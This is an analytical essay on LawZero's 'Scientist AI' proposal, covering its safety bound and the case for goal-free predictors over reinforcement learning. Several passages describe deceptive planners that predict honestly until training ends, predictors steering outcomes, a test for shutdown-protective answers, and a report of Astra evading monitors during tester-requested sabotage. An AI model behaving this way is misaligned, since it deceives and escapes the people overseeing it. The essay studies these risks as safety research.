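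Suppose a prompt contains the start of a brilliant proof. In this invented example, the model expects 1% of proofs to come from AI systems. It expects an AI to write one this good once in 100 attempts, and a person once in a million. The probability that an AI wrote it is then

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.01}{0.01 \times 0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.000001} \approx 0.99$$

and the model will nearly always continue as an AI would. If it also expects one in ten such AIs to be malign, about one continuation in ten will be what a malign AI would write. The user only asked for a good proof.

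Hubinger and colleagues compare this to a person trying their best to imitate a malign superintelligence. Nobody should trust that person, even though they are not superintelligent. The paper recommends prompts that make the model likely to predict a human author. But a prompt can only specify what the model observes, not what is true. If it includes a newspaper's web address, for example, the model can still assign some probability to someone having faked it. The same problem affects chains of thought, because trusting the reasoning means trusting whichever reasoner the model is predicting.

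The Scientist AI avoids part of this problem, because a user can ask whether a proof is valid instead of asking for the proof's next line. However, Bengio and colleagues argue that their Predictor would keep a language model's abilities, since a program could ask it how likely each possible next word is. A user could generate a dangerous author's text that way, and only the guardrail could block it.

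### The safety bound

The authors' main theorem concerns dangers that come from the Predictor itself. They call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, after the guardrail has filtered them, would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with releasing nothing. They then sort all possible Predictors into loss bands, which are groups with nearly the same score on the training objective. At every step of training,

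$$\Pr(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band of random networks before training. C_bad is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share of any band. After training, each band's dangerous share is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands can't be higher.

If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band and training makes them up to 1,000 times more common, the chance of getting one is at most one in a million. If training can make them a billion times more common, the bound is 1 and gives no protection. The theorem's bound therefore depends on how common dangerous Predictors are to begin with and how much more common training can make them. Bengio and colleagues say neither number can be computed directly in practice. In its announcement, LawZero says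 the chance of a dangerous system is "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions, but one of those conditions is that both numbers are small.

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm would require many errors that fit together. Suppose the guardrail has to misjudge 30 separate answers before the harm can happen. The table uses toy numbers and sets C_bad at 1,000.

| Why the 30 misjudgements happen | Share of dangerous Predictors | Bound after training |
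|---|---|---|
| 30 independent errors, each with probability 0.1 | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻²⁷ |
| One shared flaw, with probability 0.1, causes all 30 | 0.1 | None (the product exceeds 1) |
| One shared flaw, with probability one in a million, causes all 30 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 |

Even a very rare shared flaw matters far more than the independent errors. In a similar example from the paper, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 conversational turns each. If each misjudgement had a 1% chance and they were all independent, the share would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper describes this figure as only illustrative and says that its theorem doesn't assume independence.

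### Ruling out a shared flaw

The theorem itself allows shared flaws, which simply make R_shell large. An appendix rules them out with a further assumption, that the share of Predictors with any particular harmful pattern of errors is at most

$$e^{-d\,\Psi}$$

where d is roughly the number of independent ways in which Predictors in the band can differ, and Ψ measures how quickly harmful patterns become rare as d grows. With d = 1,000 and Ψ = 0.05, the share is about 2 × 10⁻²². With Ψ = 0.002 it is 0.14. A common shared flaw corresponds to a Ψ close to zero. The authors acknowledge that this can happen if harmful errors lie along "flat" directions, meaning changes to the network that barely affect its training score.

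The appendix also assumes that there are few harmful patterns and that random networks aren't biased towards them. To keep C_bad small, it assumes that nothing the training process is affected by, such as gradient size, distinguishes dangerous Predictors from others.

Bengio and colleagues give three reasons to expect these assumptions to hold. First, a flaw that hid a hazard would have to stay consistent across paraphrases, related questions and the system's own explanations, because training penalises contradictions among them. Second, they require a minimum share of the training questions to be about harm, so that mistakes on those questions affect the score. Third, training never rewards the harm itself, so it does not directly favour the flaw.

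This is a good reply for flaws that make answers contradict one another, but a network can also be consistently wrong. One set of weights answers every question, so a network that underestimates the danger of a poison will probably do so however the question is phrased. Comparing its answers with the exact posterior would reveal the mistake, but nobody can compute that posterior. The argument is weaker still for a Predictor that starts as a language model, because it may begin with a character like Sydney, which could influence all 30 answers.

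### An optimiser inside the predictor

Training might also produce a network that contains a planner. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that a very general predictor already makes thousands of internal decisions, such as which inputs to attend to and which calculations to run, and that training has made those decisions good at reducing error. According to this argument, if the network later found other ways to reduce error, such as seizing more computers or making people behave predictably, it would use those too.

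A reader replied that training works against this. The outcomes in the training data have already happened, so a prediction meant to influence them just scores worse. If an event happens half the time and the network predicts 80% to influence people, its average penalty rises from 0.69 to 0.92, and training weakens whatever produced the 80%.

The post argued in answer that a clever planner would predict honestly until training was over. The reader replied that a network that predicted well in training and then crashed would score just as well, so the training score gives no reason to expect a planner in particular. The reader added that a clever planner would have to develop from a clumsier one, which would sometimes mistake training for real use and give itself away. This reply seems strong for a network trained from scratch on fixed data, but a pretrained language model may already know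 what training is and how people test AI systems.

Hubinger's team lists a deceptive agent among the things a language model might be, but considers prediction the easiest objective to instil because it is simple. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter rebut six arguments that advanced imitators would cause human extinction. Most of these arguments involve a subroutine inside the imitator.

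Bengio's team replies that a hidden planner could do serious harm only through coordinated errors, which the bound already covers. But a planner would be a shared cause that coordinates those errors. The reply works only if networks containing such planners are rare to begin with and training doesn't favour them.

### Predictions that make themselves true

Accuracy doesn't always determine which prediction a system should make, as with the forecast of a drug shortage. Rubi and Johannes, who later worked on *Conditioning Predictive Models*, point out that a trusted forecast of share prices could come true whether it predicted a rise or a fall.

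They call a predictor consequence-blind if it ignores the effects of its own answer, and consequence-aware if it considers them when choosing what to say. In historical data the predictor's answers never affected what happened, so both kinds fit the data equally well. They thought a fully consequence-blind predictor was unlikely to arise by default and knew of no way to train one. Bengio tries to do so with the rule of consequence invariance, although the Scientist AI could still foresee the effects of its answers.

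Using several predictors raises a further problem. Suppose OpenAI and DeepMind each have a system that forecasts chip prices as though nobody will read its own forecast. Each system still accounts for people reading the other's forecast, so the two can arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast that neither would have reached alone. The Scientist AI's safety bound covers only a single Predictor.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) removes the incentive to steer outcomes by making predictors compete. It illustrates that incentive with a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A prediction of 90% triggers the care, which lowers the risk and makes the prediction wrong. The system's best-scoring answer is 70%, which triggers no care, so 90% of these patients die.

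The hospital could ask for both risks and then choose. But a single predictor would still do better by exaggerating the risk with care, so that the hospital withholds it. An honest forecast of 90% has an average penalty of 0.33, while an honest forecast of 20% has one of 0.50, because deaths are more predictable without care. Hudson's solution is to score each of n predictors against its rivals:

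$$S_i = s_i - \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \ne i} s_j$$

where s_i is predictor i's ordinary score for accuracy. If two predictors are equally honest, both get zero whatever the hospital does, so neither gains from making the outcome more predictable. If one claims that 95% of patients would die even with care, the other can truthfully say 20%. The hospital goes by the more hopeful forecast and gives the care, and the honest predictor wins by about 1.9 points on average.

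Hudson proves that with two or more competing predictors, the decision-maker ends up with their own preferred action. The main proofs assume that every predictor has access to the true probabilities. In small experiments, training predictors in competition also removed manipulation that models had already learned, and did so faster than only removing the incentive to manipulate. However, competition removes only the reward for steering the decision, so a predictor with some other goal could still give deliberately false predictions.

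The method would also break consequence invariance, since it scores forecasts by what happens after people act on them. But Hudson identifies a risk that consequence invariance alone can't remove. If customers keep buying whichever predictor has the best record, the market will favour predictors that make events match their forecasts, even if no developer trains them to do so.

### Beliefs that the system can't put into words

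A predictor may contain information that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call the problem of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". In the standard example, a system predicts what a security camera in a vault will show. It predicts a picture of a diamond, either because the diamond will be there or because a thief will have put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. Asking the system about the picture won't reveal which, because the picture is the same in both cases.

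The Scientist AI would let people ask whether the diamond is in the vault. Wiblin describes the aim as letting people query the model's actual beliefs directly in ordinary language. The system's stated reasons would also help, because training would penalise reasons that don't support its conclusion. Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves only part of the problem, since a network may hold beliefs that no sentence expresses. They argue that hidden beliefs can cause serious harm only through coordinated errors, so the argument again depends on the size of R_shell.

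Tools that read a network's internal activity might help, but they aren't yet reliable. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, one such tool, the activation oracle, can recover information that a model is hiding but also produces made-up explanations.

### When someone acts on the answers

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues contrasted a chess program, which is goal-directed because it prefers winning, with a classifier, which only learns to label its inputs. One critic objected that a network could classify chess moves by quality, and that playing the moves it rated best would make it a chess player without changing anything inside it.

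A defender of the proposal replied that whether a system has goals depends on how training selected its outputs. A system trained for years to raise a company's share price would almost certainly be a powerful agent. Current RL on language models is much less extreme, and training that scores only the answer is less extreme still. The defender added that if people change how they plan to use the outputs, an agent will adjust them to still get its result, while a pure predictor will give the same answer.

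The move classifier illustrates this reply. If someone plays the moves it rates worst, the game goes badly and the classifier does nothing to prevent it. The person and the classifier together play chess, but the person chooses whether to try to win. The critic agreed that agency is a matter of degree and that the proposal reduces it, but expected the safeguards to fail for superhuman systems. The objection is strongest when nobody checks the answers, for example when a company puts the system's code straight into a robot. A consistent error could then do great damage even if the system had no goal.

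### Telling the two apart

The defender's reply suggests an experiment. Researchers would ask about facts that are already settled, such as whether an unpublished drug trial succeeded, and vary only what the predictor believes will follow from its answer. As in the study of o3 by Højmark and colleagues, they could fine-tune two copies on opposite documents, so that no prompt gives the test away. One copy would learn that its operators will shut it down if it says yes, and the other that they will do so if it says no. For each question they would calculate

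$$\text{gap} = \text{logit}\, Q(\text{yes} \mid \text{yes leads to shutdown}) - \text{logit}\, Q(\text{yes} \mid \text{no leads to shutdown})$$

A predictor with no stake in the outcome should have a gap near zero. One that gave 40% in the first case and 60% in the second would have a gap of −0.81, which would suggest that it was protecting itself. Since nobody knows in advance which stakes might bias a predictor, the researchers would repeat the test with others, such as more computing power or easier questions. They could also use a simulated market in which either of two forecasts would come true if made, and see whether the predictor's choice changes when the stakes are swapped.

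A gap of zero means little unless the test can detect a predictor with goals. So the researchers would train a second predictor on the same data and select it for how well its forecasts came true in a simulation where the forecasts affect what happens. They would also train a third to imitate the original text without labels for who said what, which would show whether those labels prevent a predictor from picking up human goals.

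Testing the safety bound requires many networks. Bengio and colleagues suggest training from different random starts and searching for dangerous Predictors among those with nearly equal scores. Finding many would show that R_shell is not small, but finding none among 1,000 randomly sampled networks would show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% are dangerous. Measuring how often errors occur together would be more informative. If two misjudgements each appear in 100 of the 1,000 networks, about 10 networks should have both if the errors are independent, and close to 100 if a single flaw causes both.

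## Do the alternatives keep up with reinforcement learning?

A predictor without goals can replace today's systems only if it reasons about as well as they do. No alternative to RL has yet matched the leading models. Other methods can come close on short problems with checkable answers, but there is much less evidence that they can do so on long tasks with tools. LawZero has published no scores for a Scientist AI.

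### What the leading models use

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI's reasoning models learn through RL to reason, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model to years of work on pretraining, RL and alignment. It reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, where the solver has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them.

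OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It held back certain larger RL runs, planned for future versions of Astra, for longer, apparently because it expected them to change the models enough to need stronger safeguards.

Anthropic also uses RL, and one of its system cards has a section on monitoring a model's internal activity during that training. Among developers of open-weight models, Moonshot used RL to teach Kimi K2.5 to divide work among parallel agents, and DeepSeek kept using GRPO after R1. No developer has announced a leading model, open or closed, that was trained without RL. This is good evidence that RL works, but weaker evidence that nothing else would, because companies in a close race tend to copy what has worked for a rival.

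### The growing share of compute

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours. Pretraining the base model had taken 2.66 million GPU-hours, so RL added less than 4%. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, the company spent more than 10% as much on post-training, which includes RL, as on pretraining. xAI said in July 2025 that it had trained Grok 4 with RL at the scale of pretraining. Other closed developers rarely publish separate figures for pretraining and RL. An OpenAI executive quoted in Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet* said that training Astra took more than 100,000 GPUs, but didn't separate RL from pretraining.

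Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study what this spending buys, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They found that a model's success rate R follows an S-shaped curve as RL compute C grows:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here R_0 is the success rate before RL, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that gets the model halfway to the ceiling, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours. It reaches 40% after 10,000 hours, 50% after 30,000 and 56% after 90,000. The second tripling takes three times as much extra compute as the first and adds 6 percentage points instead of 10.

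The team could use the curve to predict the later part of a 100,000-hour run from the earlier part. Some changes to the training recipe raised the ceiling, while many others only changed how quickly the model approached it. A larger model had a higher ceiling and passed the smaller model's ceiling with a sixth of the RL compute. The team tested the models on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, so the results don't show how far the gains carried over to other kinds of tasks.

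If these curves also hold for frontier models, more RL on a fixed model and a fixed set of tasks eventually brings little further improvement. Developers can respond by using a bigger base model or new kinds of task, so researchers working on alternatives can't simply wait for RL to plateau.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) is more pessimistic about the returns. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he estimated from OpenAI's charts for o1 that matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking per question would take about 10,000 times as much RL. Early increases were affordable because RL started so small. Increasing RL tenfold raises the total cost of training by about a third when RL costs 4% as much as pretraining, but makes the total 5.5 times as large when the two cost the same.

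### What DeepSeek tried and dropped

The first version of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper describes two failed approaches that could have made training depend less on final answers.

DeepSeek tried process reward models but found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was right. Automatic labels weren't good enough, and human labels were too slow to collect at scale. Once a learned model supplied the reward, the policy learned to exploit it, and retraining the reward model used more compute and complicated the pipeline. DeepSeek still thought these models were useful for ranking finished answers.

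The other was Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's Go programs used to choose moves. DeepSeek had its model split answers into parts, searched over those parts using a network that estimated how promising each one was, and trained the model on the results. A chess position offers around 35 legal moves, but each new token comes from a vocabulary of more than 100,000, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could branch. The search then got stuck on mediocre solutions. The estimating network was also hard to train well, and without a good one the model could not keep improving from its own searches.

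Later work has partly reversed both verdicts. In November 2025, DeepSeek itself trained a language model to grade the reasoning in mathematical proofs, then used its grades to reward a model that writes proofs. The resulting system, DeepSeekMath-V2, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems. The grader reads the whole argument, so a proof can lose marks for a gap even if its conclusion is true. But the grader gives the whole proof a single score, so it avoids the problem of defining a step without solving it.

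Tree search also worked in Microsoft's *rStar-Math*, which came out in the same month as R1. Over four rounds of learning from its own searches, a 7-billion-parameter model improved its score on MATH from 58.8% to 90.0%. DeepMind's AlphaProof combined tree search with RL in the formal language Lean, where a computer checks every step, and reached silver-medal level at the 2024 IMO.

These successes are all in mathematics. DeepSeek still scored finished attempts when it trained V3.2 on reasoning and agent tasks. The two search systems also use outcome rewards, since *rStar-Math* values a step by how often it leads to a right answer, and AlphaProof learns from which proofs succeed. The proof grader is closer to what the critics of RL want because it judges the argument itself, but DeepSeek trained the grader with RL too.

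### Short problems

The earlier sampling and imitation results show that the alternatives can come within a few points of RL on short mathematics problems, as long as the problems aren't too hard for the base model. Sun and colleagues also found that the gap is fairly predictable. Their rule for converting an RL model's number of attempts into a base model's was off by about 5 points on average on four benchmarks they had not used to fit it. They could also predict an RL model's scores to within 4.2 points on average without having that model. On such tasks, a developer can apparently predict most of what RL will achieve from how well the base model does under search.

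This rule is useful to someone who wants to avoid RL, since it suggests that a known number of extra samples can provide many of the gains. However, it covers only small models, at most 16 attempts and tasks that end in one response.

### Long tasks with tools

On longer tasks, researchers have compared fine-tuned and RL-trained agents mostly on software repair. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on its own successful runs. The fine-tuned model solved 20% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs and feature requests from public software projects. RL raised this to 39%. The comparison isolates RL better than most because no stronger model supplied demonstrations at either stage. But the RL model received a great deal of training on top of the fine-tuning, and the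 team did not test what more rounds of fine-tuning would achieve with the same compute.

Imitation does much better with a strong teacher. *SWE-smith* (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 5,000 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the resulting model solved 40.2% of the same benchmark. DeepSWE, a 2025 agent of the same size trained with RL and no demonstrations, solved 42.2%. The two teams started from different Qwen models, so the two-point difference means little. The similar scores fit the results of Raoof and colleagues, whose imitation-trained agents beat other groups' RL agents. In both cases, the teacher was a model that very probably gained some of its skill through RL.

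Nobody seems to have published a comparison of RL and the alternatives on tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, using the same starting model, the same compute and demonstrations that RL had no part in shaping. The demonstrations would be a large part of the cost. If Raoof's 100,000 recorded runs were each eight hours of human work at $50 an hour, they would cost $40 million. A leading AI company could afford that, but an academic group couldn't. The workers would also need to record what they were thinking, which they don't normally do.

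RL has a practical advantage over imitation, regardless of how well it teaches. Imitation needs someone or something that can already do the task. With RL, once a developer has built an environment with a checker, the model can practise in it as often as compute allows. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers generated more than 1,800 such environments.

### LawZero's money and results

The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* reported that LawZero's funding had passed US$35 million, up from US$30 million when it started in June 2025. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed "up to" 300 million Canadian dollars, according to LawZero's own release (2026), although Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, described the money as secured. It will pay for an office in Berlin and for computing in Canada. In July,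 Nvidia had donated computing resources that LawZero (2026) planned to use for training and evaluating core components.

LawZero had roughly 40 staff in July and hoped to have 100 within a year, according to Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026). Its managers had not decided what the eventual product would be. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

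Most of LawZero's published research so far is conceptual or theoretical. The one experiment on its research page tests whether existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models can detect when researchers have disturbed their internal activity. It does not test how well a Scientist AI would reason. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* accepts that the proposal's assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing.

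Bengio told 80,000 Hours that when LawZero fine-tuned open-weight models on almost anything, their benchmark scores fell. He suspects that the developers had fitted the models too closely to the benchmarks. Some of the lost points may therefore never have reflected real ability, which complicates LawZero's plan to show that its training makes models more honest without making them less capable.

### Would it cost more?

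Bengio does not expect a Scientist AI to cost significantly more to train than today's models, since only the objective and the data processing would differ. He also expects it to be more capable than a current model given the same data and compute, because it would have to reason in explicit steps and learn what causes what, which should help it when conditions change.

Bengio and colleagues argue that contextualization removes no information from the text, so a good enough Predictor would keep a language model's abilities. But that would only make it as capable as a base model, which RL improves on. To match an RL-trained system, the Predictor and the Explainer would have to find good lines of reasoning efficiently, and how they would do this is the least detailed part of the design.

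The system would also need more compute than an ordinary pretrained model, both to prepare its training data and to answer questions. A program, probably with the help of a language model, would have to rewrite trillions of words into labelled records. In use, the system would average its answer over several sets of explanations and put at least two further questions to the Predictor for the guardrail. With ten sets of explanations per question, this could require 30 times as much reasoning as a single pass, though a developer could use fewer sets for easy questions. Reasoning models also use a lot of compute per answer, so the total might still be competitive, but nobody has measured it.

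LawZero says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. It is comparing more accurate Scientist AIs with less accurate ones. Its claim doesn't address how much accuracy a developer would get for the same money by training a conventional model with RL.

### Customers who want systems that act

A predictor that matched RL-trained models on every question might still lose the market to systems that act on their own. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern, 2016) made this case in response to proposals that AI should only give information and people should make every decision. The economic part of its argument is that people are slow. If a task takes 1,000 actions and a person spends 30 seconds approving each one, the approvals take more than eight hours. A competitor who lets the system act on its own saves that time, and users of the tool will be tempted to do the same.

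Gwern also argued that agents would become better at thinking, because the skills that let a system choose actions also let it choose which data to learn from, which calculations to run and when to stop. Suppose a system has to find the lowest of 1,000 doses at which a drug works. If it can choose each test, it can halve the range every time and finish in ten tests. If it has to learn from doses somebody else happened to test, it may need hundreds.

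The economic prediction has held up well. Bengio says companies put so much into agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck" (Goldman, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*).

Bengio replies to the argument about learning by separating two problems. The first is making the best prediction from the available data, which doesn't require acting. The second is choosing the next experiment. A good predictor can estimate how informative each experiment would be, and people or a supervised agent could then carry out the best one. This answers Gwern for a laboratory that runs a few experiments a week. It is less convincing for choices a system makes thousands of times an hour, such as which file to open next, because waiting for approval would remove most of the benefit. Bengio plans to use the agentic version for those, so he has in effect accepted that customers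 will want one.

In the meantime, Bengio wants to sell companies a guardrail for the agents they already have. It would not compete with those agents, and companies could add it without changing how they train them. There is some demand, since OpenAI already monitors all of Astra's tool use by outside customers, which it says takes significant compute. In adversarial tests, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage that the testers had requested. An independent monitor that doesn't share the agent's training would be valuable in such cases. Bengio also thinks it could use less compute than the agent, because predicting harm is a narrower job.

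A guardrail still has to keep up, to some extent, with the agent it watches. To block a harmful change to a program, it has to understand what the change does, and Bengio concedes that an agent could outwit a much less intelligent guardrail. A guardrail also leaves RL in place, because the agent would be as goal-seeking as before. Its advantage could shrink if RL-trained models become better behaved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. LawZero's executive director, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin that the staff would celebrate if everyone else's models became so safe that nobody bought theirs.

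### How much is due to unequal investment?

RL's lead on short problems did not require much money. At $2 per GPU-hour, R1-Zero's RL would have cost about $200,000, on top of an expensive base model that any other method could also have used. The alternatives therefore had a fair chance on short problems, and the best of them came close to RL on the easier ones by using more samples or a teacher model. The remaining gap is probably due to the methods themselves rather than funding.

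It is less clear whether the alternatives keep up on long tasks. Companies have spent heavily on environments, checkers and very large RL runs, and nobody has spent comparable sums on human demonstrations or on search with base models, so part of RL's lead may come from that investment. But equal spending would probably not close the gap entirely, because small errors compound over a long task and RL, unlike the alternatives, can generate its own practice.

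No one has measured a performance gap between Scientist AI and reinforcement learning. Bengio says a full-scale version would cost billions of dollars, far more than even the new government funding, so money is plainly an obstacle at that size. It is less of an obstacle for the small models he wants to train first. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. For 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, that is 4.8 × 10²² operations, or roughly 33,000 hours on a modern graphics processor, which would cost about $70,000. Even if the new objective multiplied that by ten, LawZero could still afford many runs. The lack of results so far has more to do with an unfinished training method and a small engineering team than with the price of compute.

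Bengio plans to compare these small models with ordinary open models of the same size, trained on the same data. To find out whether a Scientist AI can replace RL, LawZero would also have to compare the small models with the same open models after RL, on both short and long tasks.
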